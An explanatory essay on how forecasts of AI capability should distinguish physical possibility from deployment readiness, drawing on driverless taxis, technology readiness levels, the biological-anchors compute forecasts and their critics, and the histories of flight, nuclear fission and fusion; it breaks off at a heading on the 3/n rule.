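# Physical possibility and deployment readiness in forecasts of AI capability

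## What "it can be done" and "it works" can mean

Forecasts of AI capability are predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Governments use them to plan regulation and research funding, companies use them to decide what to build, and researchers who worry about advanced AI use them to estimate how long they have to make it safe. Much of the disagreement between forecasters comes from the word "can". Something is possible in principle if the laws of nature don't forbid it, but a product that people can buy and rely on may still be months or decades away.

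Driverless cars are the most familiar case, since engineers could show them driving long before anyone could hail one.

### Seven readings of "AI can drive a car"

| Reading | What would make it true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Physically possible | No law of nature forbids a machine that drives | A proof that some law does |
| Buildable with known methods | A design in which every part rests on existing techniques | A necessary part that still awaits a discovery |
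| Done once | One documented drive | Evidence that the drive was not what it seemed, such as a hidden driver |
| Done at a measured rate | A count of successes over enough trials, under stated conditions | A larger or fairer count with a lower rate |
| Done unattended in a stated operating domain | Routine trips there with nobody ready to step in | People who step in, on board or from a distance, or frequent failures inside the domain |
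| Done at a cost people will pay | Fares that cover the whole cost, support staff included | A service that survives only on subsidy |
| Widely adopted | A share of all trips above a threshold fixed in advance | A count below the threshold |

Knowing that something is physically possible does not tell us when it will be done. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, gives an example from computing. In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm by which a quantum computer could factor large numbers fast enough to break much of the encryption on the internet. In 2001 a group at IBM factored the number 15, which has four bits. By late 2024 the record was 35 bits, while the smallest commercial keys that Brooks lists have 1,024. At that rate of 31 bits in 23 years, the remaining 989 would take more than 700 years (Brooks says 500). This is not a reliable forecast,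 because better error correction would break the trend, but it shows how much time can pass between a sound argument that something is possible and a machine that does it.

Whether known methods are enough is a separate question, and until someone has built the thing, the answer is mostly a matter of expert judgement. Brooks, for example, argues that the makers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong data to teach the robots to use their hands. This is a criticism of their methods, and it leaves open whether a robot could ever use its hands well.

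Capability means what a system can do at least some of the time under suitable conditions, and one documented drive is enough to establish it. That drive is usually a demonstration, a success under conditions the demonstrator chose. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions, and a single drive is almost no evidence of it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat the two as independent, so a very capable system can be unreliable and a less capable one can be reliable within its limits.

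A success rate doesn't show whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time, so Rabanser and colleagues also measure consistency. They run each task several times and average (2p − 1)² over all the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed on a given task. An agent that always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, though both succeed half the time. An owner can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but no choice of tasks makes the second dependable. Across 15 AI models and two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

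A claim that a car can drive unattended means little unless it specifies the operating domain, which is the places, conditions and tasks in which the makers intend the system to work. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0, where the human does everything, to 5, where the car can handle anything a skilled driver could. At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within its domain. Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, point out that the same lane-keeping system might qualify as level 4 on a well-lit motorway, level 3 at night and level 2 in snow. A failure in snow would therefore not disprove a claim that the system reaches level 4 on a well-lit motorway.

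The difficult cases involve remote assistance, where people at a distance advise or rescue a machine that its makers describe as autonomous. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google, said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also said that the cars sometimes send staff a request for confirmation at such signals, and that a backlog of requests built up. Brooks describes junctions full of stationary Waymos. The cars were unattended in the sense that nobody sat at the wheel, but they still needed the remote staff.

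Remote staff cost money, and Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make a profit. In Scientific American's *‘Self-Driving’ Cars Begin to Emerge from a Cloud of Hype* (2021), the engineer Steven Shladover adds the cost of sensors and computing, which favours commercial fleets that earn money all day over family cars that run for an hour or two. A technology has reached deployment readiness when it works well enough, cheaply enough and with little enough help for routine use in a stated setting.

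A technology that is ready to use may still not be widely adopted. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and deciding to use them, and argue that each has its own timescale. A reviewer at Jotwell, an online law journal, gives a legal example: a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and widespread adoption of the tool by law firms is diffusion. How fast AI will diffuse is disputed.

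Success at the bottom of the table generally implies success in the rows above it. A profitable driverless taxi service proves that it is physically possible for a machine to drive, but that proof doesn't guarantee a working taxi service, and a taxi company's collapse doesn't show that machine driving is impossible. The order is not strict, though. Many cars now steer and brake for themselves on the motorway under the driver's constant supervision. These systems are widely adopted at a price people pay, although nobody claims they operate unattended.

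### NASA's scale and its AI versions

Space engineers have long needed such distinctions. According to the National Academies, NASA introduced its technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1980s, with seven levels at first and nine since a 1995 white paper. NASA's current table, *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, lists the evidence a technology needs to pass each level. At level 1 scientists have reported the basic principles, and the evidence is a peer-reviewed publication. Level 2 is a speculative application. By level 3 a laboratory experiment has confirmed the critical function, and by level 4 the main components work together on the bench. Levels 5 and 6 test increasingly faithful prototypes in realistic conditions. At level 7 a prototype works in the actual operating environment, whether ground, air or space. Level 8 is the finished product after full testing, and level 9 is that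 product after a successful mission.

The scale covers the middle of the seven readings fairly well, but it doesn't cover price or adoption. It also doesn't measure how often a system fails, which people who borrow the scale tend to overlook. The evidence for level 9 is "documented mission operational results", which one good mission may supply. That makes sense for a probe that flies once, but a taxi has to make the same sort of trip thousands of times, so its failure rate matters more. Aviation handles failure rates separately, and Rabanser and colleagues cite a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

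Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, adapted the scale for programs that learn from data. Their version starts at level 0, with ideas on a whiteboard. Researchers then work with sample data, and at level 2 with simulated testbeds. Real data from a real application become essential at level 4, where the difference between clean research data and noisy working data tends to appear. At level 5 the research team hands the project over to a product team. Engineers call this step "the valley of death" because managers struggle to find the money and people for it. Each level ends with a review, at first by the head of the laboratory and later by a wider panel that includes engineers and product staff. Projects may also move back to a lower level.

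Their most useful rule for a forecaster is that a system is only as ready as its least ready part. By that rule, a self-driving car with excellent vision but an untested routine for dead traffic lights is no more ready than that routine.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues kept NASA's nine levels and added a second axis for generality, meaning the range of tasks and conditions that a technology covers. When they wrote in 2022, for example, a robot that only vacuums floors was widely available and at TRL 9. A robot that handles varied household objects, such as laundry to fold or ornaments to move, was at about TRL 3, and a general house cleaner was at TRL 1. Cleaning robots therefore have no single readiness level, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues make the same point about machine translation.

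NASA's levels suit a device with one purpose and one mission, and this is where they fit modern AI worst. A general language model has no single purpose. Users keep finding new tasks for it after release, and it can be in routine use for one task while it is barely a prototype for another. Brooks recalls that ChatGPT, on a first try, made up Apple system calls, and he credits later assistants built specially for programming with real progress. Much of the readiness for programming belongs to the product around the model.

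The grades can also mix up readings. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put level 4 driving mostly at TRL 5. Their stated method was to grade each technology by its best performer, and they record that Waymo had been running driverless taxis in the suburbs of Phoenix since late 2020. One reason they give for the low grade is that almost no country had a legal framework for selling such systems, although they had said their grades would leave out regulatory delay. The law therefore seems to have lowered a grade meant for the technology.

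A low grade doesn't mean a long wait, either. The same report placed fully open-ended virtual assistants, able to hold a professional conversation on any topic, at TRL 1 to 3. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The report did note that large technology companies sometimes go from low levels to working products in under a year.

Others have tried to revise the scale, though none of their revisions yields a single number for AI as a whole. NASA itself concedes that information systems need more precise categories than the basic nine. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) lists rival scales for algorithms, manufacturing, human users and commercialization, and proposes another for autonomous spacecraft. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) would add a check on the people who operate a military AI system, including whether they know its limits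 and how it fails.

### Two opposite mistakes

Enthusiasts mistakenly infer that a capability is near because it is possible. Shladover reports that around 2016 nearly every major carmaker and technology company "predicted widespread deployment of automated driving systems (ADS) by 2020". They had working prototypes but lacked a good estimate of the deployment lag, the time between the first convincing demonstration of a capability and its routine use, and they wrote as if it were short. The lag is sometimes short, as it was for conversational assistants, but predicting a short lag requires evidence about the lag itself, which a demonstration does not provide.

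Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they argue that something cannot be done because it is not in use. They usually put this more mildly, as Shladover does in the same article: at the pace of 2021, "it will require decades to expand to anything approaching nationwide deployment". This claim is conditional, and it may yet turn out right. But the inference from pace is weak, because companies roll a technology out slowly for many reasons, some of which have little to do with what it can do. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report that Audi presented a car in 2017 that could drive itself in traffic jams, but could not bring the feature to market because no clear legal framework existed for it.

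Non-use is still some evidence that a system isn't ready. If a company has permission, money and strong commercial reasons to remove its human helpers but keeps them anyway, the most likely explanation is that the system still can't work without them. An outsider can infer less when other obstacles might explain the company's decision.

### Why a forecast question must name its reading

In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 Waymo had a service in San Francisco that, in Brooks's words, "looks and feels like this". The prediction missed by about eight years if "driverless" means only that the driver's seat is empty, but it still stands if the word also excludes remote staff. Brooks candidly files the case under "hemming and hawing", which shows that the original wording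 had not settled the matter.

Predictions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities, have the same weakness on a larger scale. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, defines AGI by capability. One of its six principles, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute lists them, is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the reason is that legal, ethical and safety concerns can keep a system out of use whatever its abilities. The psychologist Gary Marcus includes reliability in his 2022 definition, which requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence" and is reprinted in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). Two people using these different definitions could give dates for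 AGI ten years apart and still agree about every event in between.

A usable question about cars would have to be much narrower than "When will AI drive?" One example is whether, by the end of 2030, a company will carry paying passengers between any two addresses in San Francisco, at night and in rain, with nobody else in the car and less than one remote intervention per thousand miles. Answering it would still require someone to report the number of interventions. When Brooks wrote in January 2026, the taxi companies did not publicize how often their remote staff stepped in, and people commonly believed it was every few miles.

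## Arguments from brains, evolution and physical law

The usual argument that human-level AI is possible starts from the fact that human intelligence already exists. This is an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because at least one thing already does it. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Human brains are physical systems.
2. Human brains produce general intelligence, the ability to learn and solve problems of almost any kind.
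3. What one physical system does, another can do.
4. Digital computers are among the systems that can do what a brain does.

If all four are true, then some computer program would have general intelligence.

Dualists, who hold that minds are not wholly physical, reject premise 1. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, disputes premise 2. He regards human intelligence as highly specialized, and thinks it looks general only because people rarely notice the problems they can't solve. His objection may be a reason not to call the target "general" intelligence, but a machine with the same specialized abilities could still do human work.

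Premise 3 is false if read literally, because what an object can do sometimes depends on its material. Steel can support a bridge that butter could not. The argument needs the narrower claim that intelligence depends on how a system is organized, so that a different material with the right organization would also work. The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet, and that a simulated brain need not understand anything either. A common reply is that thinking is more like arithmetic than rain, since a simulated calculation gives a real answer. That reply is good enough for a forecast of capability, which concerns what a machine can do, whether or not it understands.

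Most of the serious dispute is about premise 4. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that brains use physical processes that no computer could calculate, though few neuroscientists agree. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith give a different argument in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) breaks their argument into steps. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. But the brain is a complex system, and they argue that nobody can build such a model of a complex system.

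Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith's evidence covers only the kinds of mathematical model we now have, so at most they have found a practical obstacle. He also denies that human-level AI requires emulating a brain. An emulation reproduces the inner process, while a simulation in his sense only has to give the same outputs for the same inputs. He adds that human-level AI only has to perform somewhere within the human range. Landgrebe and Smith ask that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport points out that human drivers aren't that reliable, and argues that the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total.

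His reply removes an objection to premise 4 but does not show that the premise is true. The premise is probably true, though not proven, because physicists know of nothing in the brain that a computer could not calculate closely enough, and because computers keep doing things that once seemed to need a mind, such as proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

Even a sound version of the argument has a modest conclusion. If the claim is only that human-level intelligence is *possible*, a brain grown in a vat would satisfy it. Saying it is *possible on a computer* requires premise 4. Saying it is *possible by training* also requires that today's main method, which adjusts the numbers in a neural network until it fits many examples, could find the right program with a practical amount of data and computing. Saying it is *possible soon* adds a claim about how fast people are getting there,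 and facts about brains provide no evidence for that. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread" to describe the gap between possibility and practice.

### How to get a date out of a brain

People have tried to get from the brain's existence to a date for AI by estimating how fast the brain computes and asking when computers will match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed around 2010, and strong AI to arrive at the same time. As Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) recounts in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, supercomputers reached that speed slightly early, in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

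Ajeya Cotra thought that forecasts of this kind had left out the computing needed to find a brain-like program. A computer fast enough to run such a program is no use until somebody finds one, and finding it may take far more computing than running it. In 2020 Cotra drafted a long report on the computing this search would need, known as "biological anchors", for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that funds work on AI risk. The report forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that would make the world economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Cotra explained the method in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021).

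Cotra started from an estimate of the brain's computing power by a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith. Synapses, the junctions between neurons, fire about once a second on average, and Carlsmith's central guess was that each firing is equivalent to between one and ten arithmetic operations. Over all the synapses, this comes to about 10¹⁵ operations a second. There are about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so the processing inside each neuron would have to take a thousand times as much computation as each synapse to dominate the total. Cotra put the uncertainty at a couple of orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and said the usual objection is that the brain must be doing more than this somewhere.

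At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs roughly 10²⁴ operations in the thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds) it takes to grow from infancy to adulthood. This is the raw form of the "lifetime anchor". If engineers could write down a baby's learning method, that much computation might be enough to produce an adult mind.

At the other extreme, the "evolution anchor" counts the computation evolution used to produce the human brain. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time over some 1.2 billion years, with nervous systems about as active on average as a nematode worm's. The total comes to about 10⁴¹ operations, or a few thousand per second for each creature.

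Between the two are anchors that start from a neural network of roughly the brain's size and ask how much it would cost to train. This depends heavily on the "horizon", which is how long the system must act before it learns whether it did well. A program that predicts the next word gets an answer at once, while a program that plays StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game. Longer horizons make every lesson more expensive. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarized the medians and the weight that Cotra gave to each anchor:

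| Anchor | What it counts | Median operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Training with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
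| Long horizon | Training with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The last 10% covers the chance that all of these are much too low.

Cotra raised the lifetime anchor from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP and still gave it little weight. Her reasons were that human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's, as cameras are compared with eyes, and that neural networks had always needed more practice than people to learn the same task. She also argued that if a transformative system cost only a million dollars to train, somebody would surely have trained one already.

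To get a date from this, Cotra added three trends. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the largest country's GDP. The result was an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052 that Cotra rounded to 2050. Cotra used the brain to estimate how much computing transformative AI would require, but the projected rate of progress toward meeting that requirement came entirely from economics and computer science.

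### The quarrel over the anchors

Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, discusses the existence proof in his 2021 essay, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and later forecasters. He agrees that people will eventually build human-level AI because brains show the problem is solvable, but he objects to the forecasters' attempts to date it. He thinks the timing depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the other two, and biology doesn't help because evolution built brains by such different means.

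Yudkowsky's clearest example is the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Nobody concludes that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in different ways. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that forecasting AI from the brain's computation seems reasonable only because we know less about how each uses it.

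I don't think the analogy is quite fair to Cotra, because computing power has clearly limited AI, while the need to run on 20 watts never has. Epoch AI notes that several methods behind modern AI were decades old and became competitive only when researchers could run them on bigger machines. That is a reason to count operations, but it comes from the history of AI rather than from the brain.

The other main reply is that the anchors were meant to bound AI timelines, not to pinpoint a year. Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, made it in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. He argued that training one giant model is a brute-force method, so if it would work by 2050, cleverer methods should work sooner. The forecast is then a soft upper limit on the wait.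 Yudkowsky includes a version of this reply in his own dialogue and partly concedes it. He admits a tension between calling the estimate uninformative and calling it predictably too late. He then explains that the method gives little information about timing, and that he expects AI sooner on other grounds. He also doubts that the brute-force method would work at all, and if it wouldn't, the forecast sets no upper limit. Even the evolution anchor is an unreliable upper limit, since it counts the activity of the worms' nervous systems but leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world they lived in.

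Training runs passed the raw lifetime figure of 10²⁴ operations within two years of the report. Google's language model PaLM, from April 2022, used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations according to Epoch AI, and the largest runs have since passed 10²⁶. PaLM was trained on far more text than any person could read, but it couldn't do an adult's job, and economic growth carried on as before. Matching the computation of a human lifetime therefore did not produce the abilities of a human adult. This counts against Moravec's style of argument much more than against Cotra's, because Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and adjusted it to a figure well above the computation used for PaLM.

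Cotra's own dates soon moved, although Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation had not changed. Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median around 2040. The reasons included a lower bar for what would count as transformative, more optimism about training with short horizons, and the surprising pace of recent progress.

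In 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, using John Crox's comparison of the assumed trends with later data. Cotra's model and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson had put the growth of "effective compute", the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, at about 3.6-fold a year. It grew about 10.7-fold. The two forecasters were nearly right about spending and chip prices. Most of the error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year but which improved about threefold.

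Cotra had taken the rate for algorithms mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a famous program from 2012, halved about every 16 months. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that progress on a narrow, well-defined task would probably be faster than progress towards transformative AI. This adjustment moved the estimate further from the actual rate. Cotra acknowledged in the report having spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

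Alexander describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it would take nearly 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and under 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. A tenfold error in the estimate for the brain shifts the date by only two years or less, even at the slower rate. Alexander also found that the choice of anchor hardly mattered, because the high and low anchors roughly cancelled out. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's version of the model, the result was 2030.

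Alexander counts this in the method's favour, since two corrected inputs would have made the forecast look prescient. Perhaps so, but 2030 matches only what other forecasters now expect, and they may be wrong. Alexander's verdict on Yudkowsky is mixed. The new paradigm Yudkowsky thought likely had not arrived by early 2026, and progress had been smoother and more measurable than he allowed. But his expectation that 2050 was too late looks right. He had argued that either existing methods would succeed quickly or researchers would find better ones, and so far the first seems to be happening.

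### Whether training could find the program

Cotra assumed that training could produce a mind if given enough computing power. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that no realistic amount would be enough, and offer a mathematical proof. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't dispute premise 4. They dispute the inference that if a computer can run a mind, training can produce one.

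They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with ideal conditions: perfect data about what people do in different situations, and free use of any learning method, present or future. The engineer wants a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance. For a situation *s*, let *B*ₛ be the set of behaviours a person might show and *B* the set of all possible behaviours. The program has to satisfy

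Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

where *n* is the length of the description of the situation. The margin ε(*n*) may be tiny and may shrink as situations get more complex, so long as it shrinks no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. Dr Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time, only with a probability that meets the same weak condition.

The proof links this task to one that is already known to be hard. Suppose you receive a stream of inputs with yes-or-no labels. You are promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you must decide which is true. A 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this problem is intractable, meaning roughly that the work needed grows unmanageably fast as the inputs get longer. Now suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method.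 You could run it on the labelled stream and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, the perfect predictor must exist, and you would have solved the hard problem quickly. Since nobody can do that, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia has no such method. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades is at best a "decoy", and that its likeness to human thought will break down under rigorous testing.

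Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that van Rooij and colleagues describe the data as human behaviour, but that their proof requires the learning method to work on any data a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is only one source of such data, and it is highly structured. A record of chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. A method could learn very well from human behaviour and still fail on the artificial data in the proof.

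Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also rule out things that computers can already learn. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Learning to sort those photographs should therefore be intractable too, but researchers did it in 2012. The same reasoning would rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

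A proof that avoided this problem would need to define human behaviour mathematically and then show that this particular source of data is hard to learn from. It would probably also have to account for the built-in biases of real learning systems, some of which suit certain kinds of data very well. Showing that some part of human behaviour is hard to learn would not be enough. For example, nobody can learn to predict messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key, but that is no obstacle to building a useful mind. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that training will succeed, and leaves the question open.

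I think Guerzhoy is right about the proof. Still, anyone who uses the existence argument should accept one idea behind the proof, that a program can exist and run fast without being findable from examples of what it does. Good ciphers are an example. The existence of brains therefore doesn't guarantee that training will find an equivalent program.

Evolution shows that a blind search can find general intelligence, as well as that general intelligence is physically possible. But as Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom noted in 2012, only creatures intelligent enough to ask the question can observe that evolution succeeded, and they would observe this even if it succeeded on one planet in a trillion. We therefore can't infer much from our own case about how lucky the search had to be. Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence less exposed to this bias, such as the fairly clever octopuses and crows that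 evolved on branches of the tree of life far from ours. These animals suggest that a good part of the path to general intelligence doesn't depend on a fluke, though they don't show whether the same is true of the final steps.

### Exploratory engineering

Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote some of the first detailed work on nanotechnology, argues for possibility in another way, which he calls exploratory engineering. The engineer designs a machine that nobody can yet build and asks whether it would work under known physical law. The design may use only well-tested physics, and it must work with a wide margin under pessimistic assumptions about anything uncertain. The engineer prefers parts that are easy to analyse, even if they would be clumsy or inefficient in practice. If the design works under these constraints, future engineers with better tools should be able to do at least that well.

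The classic success is spaceflight. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published calculations showing that a rocket burning liquid fuel could escape the Earth. Sputnik reached orbit 54 years later. Tsiolkovsky's physics was sound, but it could not show how long reaching orbit would take, because that depended on engines, guidance systems and the military budgets of two superpowers.

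Drexler applied the method, most fully in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, to machines that would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. He also had an existence proof in the ribosome, the structure in living cells that assembles proteins piece by piece from genetic instructions.

Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, argued in 2001 that Drexler's proposed molecular machines were impossible for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms at once, and the "fingers" needed to control them all would be too fat to fit into the space. The fingers would also be sticky, because atoms would bond to them and not come off. Drexler answered in 2003 that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes do precise molecular work without them. Smalley replied that ribosomes and enzymes need water, and that their chemistry can't make a silicon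 crystal or steel. Drexler said his machines would be dry and would hold reactive molecules in position mechanically, as a factory holds parts. Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the way you want.

No experiment settled the matter, and Smalley died in 2005. In 2006 a review by the US National Research Council concluded that the theoretical calculations could be made, but that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speed that such systems would eventually achieve. That seems fair. Smalley's argument about fingers did not refute the designs in *Nanosystems*, but the ribosome proves only that wet, protein-based assembly works, and Drexler wanted something much broader. The rest depended on his calculations, and their safety margins could protect only against difficulties he had thought of.

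The brain is a working example of general intelligence, whereas no working example of Drexler's dry factories exists. But Drexler could calculate whether a gear would hold together, and AI researchers have no comparable theory for calculating from a design on paper whether a program would be generally intelligent. Exploratory engineering is therefore of limited use in AI.

### Birds, the sun and the chain reaction

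AI enthusiasts often cite flight and sceptics fusion. The nuclear chain reaction is a useful third case because scientists achieved it so quickly.

| | Flight | Chain reaction | Fusion power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural example | Birds | None known at the time | The sun |
| Clear statement of the idea | George Cayley's fixed-wing design, 1799 | Leo Szilard, 1933 | Arthur Eddington, 1920 |
| First success | Wright brothers, 1903 | Chicago Pile-1, 1942 | US National Ignition Facility, 2022 |
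| Years from idea to success | 104 | 9 | 102 |
| First regular service | Passenger airline in Florida, 1914 | Power station at Obninsk, near Moscow, 1954 | None yet |

Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but they were a poor guide to how to build a flying machine. Would-be aviators spent centuries on flapping wings. Cayley made progress by departing from the bird's design and using a rigid wing for lift and a separate device for thrust, but the engines of his day were far too heavy. By 1900 petrol engines were light enough, and the main unsolved problem was control. The Wrights worked on it with kites and gliders, and tested some 200 small wing shapes in a home-made wind tunnel. They failed often but were able to keep trying.

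Eddington made the existence argument for fusion in 1920, when he told an audience that if the stars run on the energy inside atoms, this brings "a little nearer to fulfilment our dream of controlling this latent power". But the sun holds its fuel together by gravity, which requires the mass of a star. It also burns so slowly that a cubic metre of its core gives off only a few hundred watts, about as much as a compost heap. A power station has to produce far more power per cubic metre, in a far smaller space. The usual designs use magnets instead of gravity and need temperatures of about 150 million degrees, ten times hotter than the centre of the sun. The sun therefore proves that fusion happens, but it is almost no evidence that a reactor can do it.

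In the 2022 experiment at the National Ignition Facility, lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a fuel pellet, which released 3.15. This was a net gain in the fuel, but the facility as a whole was still far from one because the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. If a bomb counts, people first released fusion energy on a large scale in 1952, and the wait was 32 years.

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, had no natural example. In September 1933 he read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and it occurred to him that an element which released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one would sustain a growing reaction. He didn't know of any such element. He patented the idea, tested several candidates without success, and by late 1938 had almost given up. That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium struck by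 neutrons yields much lighter elements, which Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained as the nucleus splitting. Four years later Enrico Fermi's team had a reactor running under a sports stand in Chicago. (Nature had in fact got there first. In 1972 French scientists found that uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a chain reaction about two billion years ago.)

Work went fast after the discovery of fission, partly because physicists could track a single number, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. It had to exceed 1, and Fermi's trial piles had reached about 0.87 in 1941. The materials, graphite and uranium, were hard to purify but otherwise ordinary. The first reactor needed no exotic conditions and produced about half a watt. The work was also well funded because of the Second World War.

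Being able to measure progress does not ensure that it will be fast. Since the 1950s, fusion researchers have had a measure that combines the fuel's density, its temperature and how long it stays confined. They improved it about ten-thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, but the next step needed a reactor so large that building it took an international treaty. The partners in that reactor, ITER, signed the agreement in 2006. It is still under construction in southern France, and research is currently scheduled to start in 2034. The Wright brothers, by contrast, could try a new wing in an afternoon. I suspect this difference in the cost and speed of each attempt explains more than any difference in the strength of the existence proofs, since the fastest of the three projects began without one.

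In this respect, AI looks more like flight than fusion, because researchers constantly run small experiments and can measure the results. But the largest training runs have become very expensive, and making a system reliable may require a different kind of experiment from making it capable.

The comparison also depends heavily on the starting date. Flight took 104 years from Cayley but 12 from Otto Lilienthal's first successful glides in 1891. The chain reaction took 46 years from the discovery of radioactivity, nine from Szilard's idea, and four from the discovery of fission. A forecaster can make human-level AI look near by starting from the deep-learning successes of 2012, or far off by starting from Alan Turing's 1950 paper, and both starting points are legitimate.

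The people closest to the work were no better at judging how near they were to success. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. In early 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, put the chance at ten per cent. Yudkowsky uses flight and nuclear weapons to argue that experts often miss an invention two years before it happens. They sometimes do, but these are again selected examples. Fusion researchers have been too optimistic for decades, and stories of experts who correctly said that something was fifty years off are rarely retold.

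Three cases are too few to support a general rule, and these three are famous because of how they turned out. A fairer sample would start from a list drawn up in advance, such as every natural ability that engineers in 1900 hoped to copy, and follow each item to the present, including the forgotten ones. Flight shows that a long wait can end suddenly, and fusion shows that a sound existence proof can still leave a century of work, but without such a list we cannot estimate how often to expect either outcome.

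## What repeated success shows about reliability

Once a machine has done something, people no longer need examples from nature, such as birds or brains, to show that it is possible. They then want to know how often the machine will succeed. Usually their only evidence is its record of past attempts, and a short record of successes is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

### The 3/n rule

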